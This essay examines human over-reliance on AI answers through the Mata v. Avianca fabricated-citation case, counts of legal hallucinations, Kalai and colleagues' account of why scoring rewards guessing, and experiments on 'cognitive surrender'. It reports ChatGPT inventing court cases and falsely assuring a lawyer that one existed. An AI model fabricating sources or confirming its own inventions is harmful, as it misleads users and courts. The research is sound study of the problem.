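Those who think models understand nothing have also drawn conclusions about users. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare human judgement with text generation at seven stages. People start from perception and social contact, whereas a model starts from text. People can also notice that they are unsure and withhold judgement. The other five differences are in how each parses a situation, draws on experience, is motivated, reasons about causes, and applies values.

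Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that people now often accept fluent answers in place of justified belief, a condition they call "epistemia". Someone with a plausible answer feels that they know something, although nobody has evaluated it. They distinguish this from automation bias, which means trusting a source too much and so presupposes that the source could deserve trust. In their view, a language model cannot deserve trust because it has no way to form or revise beliefs, so epistemia persists even when every answer is correct.

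This often describes users accurately. A patient who reads that their chance of disease is 2% and believes it without further thought has a correct answer but has not exercised any judgment. The claims about models are less certain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models rely on correlations and build no causal model of the world, which is hard to reconcile with the preeclampsia experiment. They cite studies in which models failed at unfamiliar causal problems, but the taxi model shows that a system can fail such tests while containing an accurate map.

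Their account also makes many ordinary beliefs seem defective. Someone who reads on a timetable that a train arrives at 4:15 hasn't evaluated the claim either, and the timetable has no beliefs. People accept this because the railway's staff check timetables and have to answer for mistakes.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object along these lines. They accept the warning about fluent answers but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a person with a body, colleagues, institutions and a reputation to lose, and a model considered without its users, its search tools or the company that runs it. People also reason badly on their own, and much of what makes human knowledge reliable comes from written records, replication and hostile reviewers. A telescope doesn't perceive anything, but astronomers can learn from it because they have procedures for checking its output.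 Cabitza and Colombo would therefore ask which task people have delegated to the model, where somebody checks the result, and who is responsible for it.

### Whether users need a view of what the model understands

Queloz and Beckmann think that users cannot avoid asking what the model itself has understood. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis. She couldn't tell from a 95% score on a medical benchmark whether this diagnosis is one of the model's errors. She could look at how the model did on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. So she has to ask whether the model is responding to how the disease works or only to superficial features of the description. She may prefer to call this "tracking the causal structure", but in their view she is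 still asking whether the model understands.

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding by what happens inside the model. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output is controlled by "sound circuitry", internal mechanisms that reflect the relevant structure of the subject, and the case activates those mechanisms correctly. They call the account polyphonic because many mechanisms of uneven quality usually contribute at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates that the total is around 92 and another computes the last digit, 5. The two pathways together give 95, which neither could produce alone.

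Abilities that usually go together in people can occur separately in a model. In one experiment, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. When it then had to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft" to match "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. A user who expects a model to follow a rule because it explained the rule well, as a teacher would expect of a pupil, may therefore be wrong.

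Correct answers can mislead too. Another group of researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on actors' names, because some appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Replacing a name from one group with a name from the other often reversed the classification.

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a doctor can't trace the circuits of a commercial model between appointments. Queloz and Beckmann suggest rougher tests. A user can try an unfamiliar case, change wording that shouldn't affect the answer, or change a fact that should. This resembles the test for people in Hills's list, in which someone has to draw the right conclusion after the facts have changed.

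Still, Queloz and Beckmann probably overstate how often users need an opinion about whether an AI understands. Doctors order blood tests without wondering whether the laboratory's analyser understands blood. In routine cases, a tool's good record on many similar patients may be all a doctor needs. Queloz and Beckmann's argument applies best to unusual cases, where nobody knows which record is relevant.

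*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) focuses on the reader rather than on whether the model understands. It draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, and reserves "understanding" for people, who read from within a history and a tradition and can answer for their readings. A model produces candidate readings, which guide action only after a person interprets them. That interpretation then shapes the person's next question. Bender and Koller similarly argue that the octopus's praise for the catapult seems meaningful only because A makes sense of it.

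Razeghi thinks the main danger is that people treat a candidate reading as settled. For example, a lawyer might accept a fluent case summary that omits the dissenting opinion. Razeghi also expects people to check less as they get used to fluent answers. As a safeguard, users can ask for competing readings, trace each one to the passages that support it, and record who approved the final choice. The paper proposes concepts and procedures but doesn't test them.

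This approach suits statutes, scripture and poems, which can often support several defensible readings. It is less useful to the patient in the earlier example. "You very likely have the disease" is false in every interpretive tradition, and asking for a second interpretation helps only if the patient can tell which of the two is based on correct arithmetic.

### Four combinations of model and reader

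The model's understanding and the reader's can vary independently. The table uses Queloz and Beckmann's standard of understanding for models and Hills's for readers. The model behaviour comes from the experiments above, but the readers are invented.

| | Reader understands | Reader does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Model understands** | Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests asking a pregnant woman about her vision. Her obstetrician recognises the signs of preeclampsia and can explain why the question matters. | The woman's partner reads the same suggestion and asks her the question, but has no idea what a "yes" would mean. |
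| **Model does not understand** | GPT-2 labels a film review positive because of an actor's name. An editor who has read the review sees that it is hostile and corrects the label. | Another editor posts the label without reading the review, and couldn't say what in it would count for or against the film. |

Searle would move the first row's examples into the second, because he thought no program understands anything just by running. Someone who accepts conceptual role semantics might credit the film classifier with a little understanding of words such as "dull". Neither change would move a reader from one column to the other. If the woman's blood pressure had been normal, a different question might have been more useful. Her partner would have no way of knowing that, whether or not Claude understood preeclampsia.

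## Court filings that cite cases which do not exist

Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, without a theory of machine understanding. In 2023 two New York lawyers became famous for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Their case, Mata v. Avianca, is still the standard example of over-reliance on a chatbot, though the usual account leaves out some of what the lawyers knew.

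Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

### What the lawyers asked and what they checked

Judge P. Kevin Castel set out the facts when he sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Schwartz's firm mostly worked in state courts, and its research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled [paused] by bankruptcy". The output supported this position but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings,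 and for "more cases", and got summaries and excerpts of decisions. In the prompts Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was right.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca checked it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but did not look up any of the cases. He was relying on Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than twenty-five years.

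Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz put together the excerpts from ChatGPT, and LoDuca swore to them without asking any questions.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case", referring to one of the decisions. ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. Castel was not convinced that Schwartz had tried to verify his sources and was too trusting, as people often tell the story. Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that he had asked before giving the cases to the court, but his second said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. He had also searched for the full Varghese decision without finding it. He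 explained that he "just never thought it could be made up" and thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

The confirmation he got each time he asked was not evidence that the case existed. The same program had generated both the case and the confirmation without consulting a database.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly, and ordered them to send letters to Mata and to every real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He had no objection to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the two lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

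### A citation with nothing behind it

The full citation was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). To a lawyer, this means that the decision starts on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, and that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit issued it in 2019.

| Part | In the citation | What a lookup finds |
|---|---|---|
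| Parties | Varghese, China Southern Airlines | The court's electronic records, which go back to 2010, list no party called Varghese |
| Volume and reporter | 925 F.3d | A real volume |
| Page | 1339 | Part of another case, *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts on page 1291 |
| Court | 11th Cir. | A real court, but a different one decided *J.D. v. Azar* |
| Year | 2019 | The right year for that volume |

Each part of a made-up citation has the right form, and some parts even fit together. A reader who knows the citation rules will find nothing wrong, because the rules only cover how to refer to a case. Legal citations have no equivalent of the last digit of a credit card number, which is calculated from the other digits so that a shop's software can reject many mistyped numbers without contacting a bank. Even a card number that passes this check may not belong to any account.

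The excerpt of the decision was easier to doubt. It starts with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but the plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who missed a flight from Bangkok because of overbooking. His bankruptcy changes from one legal type to another without explanation. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Anyone trying to follow the events would soon lose track of who was suing and why. But this incoherence was a weakness of the early 2023 chatbot. A current model could write a coherent fake, which readers could detect only by looking up the case.

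### Why models generate such strings

A plausible but false output is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three co-authors offered an explanation with one part about training and another about tests.

A model that generates a citation token by token usually gets the format right, because the format appears very often in the training text. But no pattern determines which case starts on page 1339 of a given volume. The model can get such a fact right only if the training text contained it, and even then it may not retain a fact that appeared only once.

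Kalai and his co-authors use birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to give wrong dates for at least about 20% of them after this first stage of training. Similarly, thousands of documents cite a landmark court decision, while an obscure one may appear once or never. Schwartz's prompts were harder still because they asked for decisions that may not have existed, in which case the only correct response was that there were none.

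Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. The resulting scores can be misleading. In OpenAI's results on a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy score, although it made almost three times as many errors.

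Kalai and his co-authors propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a guess with an even chance of being right loses one point on average.

The first part of this account applies less to models that can search a database, because they don't have to recall the citation. The second part may help explain why fabrication hasn't declined steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late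 2025. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Even the lowest of these rates is a problem in a long document. If each citation independently had a 1.23% chance of being fabricated, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one fabrication. At a rate of 6.57%, that chance would be 87%.

### The count since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

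The quarterly case counts have started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth, and he attributes the decline mainly to better models. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. The legal-data company Vaquill recorded his total as 2,184 on October 12, so he added 150 cases in six weeks, and at least 33 of them must belong to earlier quarters. Courts also rule some time after a filing, so a drop in decisions is weak evidence of a drop in current filings.

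Of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's October count, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. But cases involving lawyers have grown quickly, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* names Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, among those caught, so the problem is not limited to small firms like Schwartz's. Judges have made the same mistake. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft error-filled rulings, which the judges had withdrawn.

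The typical fine has not gone up. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among American lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, which is less than the fine in Mata, although the largest was about $110,000 including the other side's legal fees. Some courts now go beyond fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who barred a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations in three filings. Judges often tie the penalty to how the lawyer acted after someone noticed the fake citations, as Castel did in Mata.

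Warnings don't always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

### A consultant's report

Fabricated citations also appear in documents that no opposing lawyer checks. In 2025 the Australian government published a report for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000. The report was about the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed unlikely for her. He also found other references to works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded the last instalment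 of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o.

The government department said that the report's findings and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but it is hardly reassuring. If a claim stays the same after its sources are removed, either the evidence for it was elsewhere or nobody had relied on evidence. Rudge caught the errors because he knew the field. The officials who accepted the report could have looked up the same references, but they had no reason to find any of them odd.

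### How far the cases support a general conclusion

It is tempting to conclude from more than two thousand cases that people commonly accept whatever a chatbot writes. Charlotin himself warns that his database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. The number of recorded cases is roughly a product of four quantities:

AI-assisted filings × share with a fabrication left in × share of those that someone notices × share of those that a judge writes about

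Only the second has much to do with over-reliance. The count could rise because more people use AI, because opponents have learned to look for fake citations, or because judges have become less patient, even if users are checking more carefully. Nobody knows the first number. Garner points out in *Bryan Garner on Words* that no bar association surveys how carefully lawyers check their citations either. Charlotin, who has seen more of these cases than almost anyone, told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many, "all things considered".

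Researchers can avoid part of this problem by checking every citation in a large collection, whether or not anyone complained. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, did this for millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT. They suggest that people were always bad at citations and that AI fabrications are very hard to distinguish from human errors at this scale. The steady rate may therefore mean either that fabrications are rare or that the study couldn't separate them from human errors.

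*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The audit found a sharp rise in nonexistent references after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Most of these references got past the people who screen papers, so at least in science, the detected cases are a small part of the total.

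The court cases are also poor evidence about what users believed. Schwartz may have trusted ChatGPT when he wrote the brief, but by the time he submitted the excerpts he had several reasons for doubt, and Castel found that he had consciously avoided learning the truth. That is closer to dishonesty than to automation bias. LoDuca's failure would have been the same if a careless junior colleague had invented the cases. Both men vouched for claims they had no grounds of their own to believe, and under court rules the person who signs is responsible for that.

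Connecting a model to a search engine reduces fabrication but doesn't end it. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in November 2026, apparently taking it from an AI answer in an internet search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which commercial research tools that retrieve real legal documents still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The study also counted answers as hallucinations if their sources existed but did not support them.

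### Real cases, wrongly described

False quotations and false statements of law may be replacing invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that an American appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes these forms. A person with no legal training can check in a minute whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading and understanding the decision, which is the work the lawyer was hoping to avoid.

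Software appears to have the same difficulty. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted genuine citations in different ways, then gave models the passage and the cited text and asked whether the citation supported the point. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when an unrelated case replaced the right one. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions. They often missed the rest because they accepted a page that was merely on the same topic. The models that caught more of these errors also tended to flag more valid citations. GPT-4o caught 61% and flagged 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%.

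Models may be better at catching false accounts of what a court decided than at catching wrong page numbers, which are a less serious error. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to a legal database caught 83% of misrepresented cases and 95% of altered quotations, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About six in ten of the passages it flagged had no errors, so someone would still have to read the decisions. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full decision and a one-line description of it. The best model reached 97% accuracy, but the models had more trouble recognizing when a decision did not address the claim in the description than when it contradicted the claim.

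These experiments tested software, so they don't show how often lawyers miss such errors. A Delaware case described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) suggests how lawyers might miss them. A lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the other side objected that it contained invented quotations. The next day he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

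## Experiments in which people accept wrong answers from an assistant

Unlike court records, an experiment can show how often people would have gone wrong without AI, if the researchers decide in advance when the AI will be wrong and choose at random who gets to use it. Several experiments in 2026 did this, and the most prominent introduced the term "cognitive surrender" to the debate.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

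Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles because many people already know the originals.

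In Study 1, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone, and another 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model much weaker than the leading models of December 2026. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they entered their own final answers.

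People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it scored 71.0% on the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% on the others. Those two scores include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never consulted it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The last figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier results in which 455 people tried similar puzzles unaided. They got 38% right and gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants probably accepted the chatbot's wrong answer because they had already reached it.

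On puzzles where the chatbot would be wrong, people consulted it 52.8% of the time and followed it in 79.8% of those cases, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of these puzzles. But their accuracy was only 14.3 percentage points below that of the group without a chatbot. If access had no other effect on these puzzles, the chatbot caused roughly a third of the accepted errors, and people would have got the other two-thirds of those puzzles wrong anyway. The data are not enough to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' self-reliance rate, because participants did not have to answer before consulting the chatbot.

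Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. People working alone overestimated their score by about 20 points, and those with the chatbot by about 26. Confidence did not fall noticeably among people who happened to face more wrong answers, presumably because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Studies 2 and 3, all participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which served as the unaided baseline. In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the unaided puzzle and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with the chatbot.

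Shaw and Nave had expected hurried people to rely on the chatbot more, but found little sign of this. People with a time limit consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others, and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6%. Under time pressure, those who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. But they had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from the other participants in other ways. Across the three studies, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to answer incorrectly when the chatbot was wrong, and people who scored well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

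Study 3 recruited 450 people online. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more than half of them. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not become suspicious of everything it wrote.

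Some of the improvement probably came from people working harder on the puzzles. The group with pay and feedback scored 64.2% on the unaided puzzle, compared with 42.4% for the control group. People who can solve a puzzle themselves can more easily reject a wrong answer to it. Study 3 also can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback, because the same people got both.

### "System 3", surrender and offloading

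Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 1 produces the answer "10 cents", and checking it with System 2 shows that the prices don't add up. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning that an AI carries out outside the brain. They describe it as automated, based on data, and responsive to what the user does. According to Wharton (2026), the business school where both work, they consider System 3 as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation.

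The theory describes two main ways of using System 3. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a defined part of a task but stays in charge of the whole. Someone might set up an equation for the price of the ball, have the chatbot solve it, and check that the two prices add up to $1.10. In cognitive surrender, the person reads the puzzle briefly and takes the chatbot's answer without thinking further. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why calculators, which left the reasoning to the student, did not harm what students remember in the way that generative AI seems to.

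Shaw and Nave think surrender is broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors. By their definition, a person can surrender to a right answer as easily as to a wrong one. But they could not observe whether anyone had stopped thinking, so they inferred it from people's answers, using only cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted it as surrender when people gave the chatbot's answer (73.2% of cases), and as offloading when people rejected that answer and got the puzzle right (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

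These categories don't fit the definitions well. A person counts as surrendering even if they think hard, arrive at "10 cents" on their own and then find that the chatbot agrees. Someone who ignores the chatbot's reply and solves the puzzle alone counts as offloading, although they handed nothing over. The measure also depends on skill. Under time pressure the share of offloading fell by about 12 points, but about 8 of those points reflected a rise in people who rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one.

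It is also unclear what the theory gains by calling the chatbot a third system of thought. The theory mainly predicts that people's accuracy will rise and fall with the chatbot's, but the same would happen if they took advice from a clever friend or copied from a printed answer key. Shaw and Nave did not compare the chatbot with either. Still, their experiments show that many people will accept a wrong answer from a chatbot when half a minute's thought could have exposed it.

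### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In these studies participants were either right or wrong, but outside the laboratory people can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less likely to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or say they didn't know. Web text rarely mentions such details, so Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun, nearly always got them wrong.

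In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies showed one of three replies recorded in Study 1a. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

| Study | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
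|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded replies | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment before every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared without a request | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake in Studies 2 to 4, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without AI or money, people rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 27.6% right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10.0%.

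The scores suggest that most people just copied the AI's replies. Two of the 18 recorded replies, one for a white uniform and one for a green turtle, matched answers that Marcoccia and colleagues accepted. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11% on average, close to what participants with AI scored. But some of the right answers they gave up would have been guesses. People without AI could easily guess the turtle's color, for example, because green, brown and blue all counted as right.

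Copying the AI's answers led to larger losses when money was at stake. In Study 3, people without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, and would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions under the payment rule. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and would have lost about 36 cents. The prospect of losing money made people ask the AI somewhat less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and made them a little more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that putting money at stake would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no clear evidence of this.

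### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's work. The closest is a set of four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

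People learned to distrust an inaccurate model only if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%.

Feedback did not always protect people. The first experiment, which used GPT-4.5, ended with a question about which the participant had been very unsure. The model persuaded 61% of the people who had just watched it get four questions wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched answers by chance, so the model's arguments still had some effect. The model was no more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

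These results help answer a question that Shaw and Nave's third study left open, whether feedback or pay mattered more. Feedback without pay had a large effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments, while pay without feedback had a fairly small one in the film studies. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but most of the rise in rejected answers from 20.0% to 42.3% may have come from the feedback. People seldom get such quick and clear feedback outside the laboratory. They tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't already know, and it may take years to find out that financial or dietary advice was bad.

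### How often the chatbot has to be right

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time by design. Their results can also be used to work out how good a chatbot would have to be for access to help on average. Suppose it is right on a proportion p of the puzzles. In Study 1, people with access scored 71.0% on the puzzles where it was right and 31.5% on the rest, so their expected score is

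31.5 + (71.0 − 31.5) × p.

This exceeds the unaided score of 45.8% when p is greater than 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. The unaided score is an estimate with a 95% confidence interval from 42.5% to 49.2%, and the ends of that interval give break-even points of 28% and 45%.

By this calculation, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time should have helped, and in four of the five conditions it did.

| Condition | Accuracy without the chatbot | Average accuracy with access |
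|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, control group | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The exception is the group with pay and feedback, who did well on their own and so had less to gain. Their break-even point is about 53%, compared with 31% for the control group in the same study.

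The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot just as often whatever its reliability. Jones and colleagues' results make this plausible for people who get no feedback, since a bad model persuaded them about as often as a good one did. People who get feedback would probably follow a good chatbot more and a bad one less, and both changes would help them. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious, and assumes that the chatbot's errors would be as tempting as the ones Shaw and Nave planted.

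Real chatbots score far above these break-even points on puzzles of this kind. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* cites results that include a score of 96% for a 2023 version of ChatGPT. If Shaw and Nave's participants had used a chatbot that accurate the way they used the one in the experiment, they would have scored about 69%, which is 23 points better than working alone but 27 points worse than copying every answer. They would have lost more points by not opening the chatbot than by believing its wrong answers.

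### Whether deferring was a mistake

Participants in these experiments had reasons to expect right answers. GPT-4o could normally solve such puzzles, and Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make it fail. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues tested three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on their film questions. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models would reasonably expect help with a film question.

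Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether following advice is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe at the time. If a friend with an excellent memory for films says that the uniform was yellow, most people will answer "yellow" rather than "I don't know". They haven't reasoned badly, even if the friend has misremembered. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

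A defender of deference still has to say when a check is worth making. Its expected value is roughly

(1 − p) × d × L,

where p is the chance that the chatbot is right, d is the chance that the check would catch an error, and L is the cost of an error. Take a puzzle worth 20 cents and a 20-second check that catches half of all errors. If the chatbot is right half the time, each check is worth 5 cents, which comes to $9 an hour. If it is right 96% of the time, each check is worth 0.4 cents, or 72 cents an hour. Few people would bother for that, though they should if the answer were the dose of a dangerous drug.

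The participants who accepted "10 cents" without adding up the prices may have been acting sensibly on what they knew, at least until feedback showed them that the chatbot was often wrong. It is harder to defend the paid participants who saw its errors and still accepted more than half of its wrong answers, or a confidence of 76 out of 100 about a detail in an obscure film. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes appropriate delegation from deference beyond a system's demonstrated capabilities. By that standard, a chatbot's past success with arithmetic is a good reason to trust its arithmetic but gives little reason to trust it about which car a character drives.

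### Good advice that people don't use

Most research on advice has found that people rely on it too little. In a typical experiment, people estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate and then give a final answer. If a person guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 132, they have moved 32% of the way. When the two estimates are independent and equally good, moving halfway is usually best. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, they moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards those with neutral descriptions, and only 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality.

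The low figures might just mean that people couldn't tell how good their advisers were. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested this at the University of Milano-Bicocca with 89 people and seven simulated advisers, which were not language models. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction in which they thought most of the coherent dots were moving, and rated their confidence. They then saw the adviser's mark and its confidence, and gave a final answer. One adviser was more accurate than the participant and another was less accurate. A third was overconfident and a fourth too cautious. The fifth adviser's confidence ratings were a good guide to whether it was right, and the sixth's were a poor one. The seventh matched the participant's skill and confidence.

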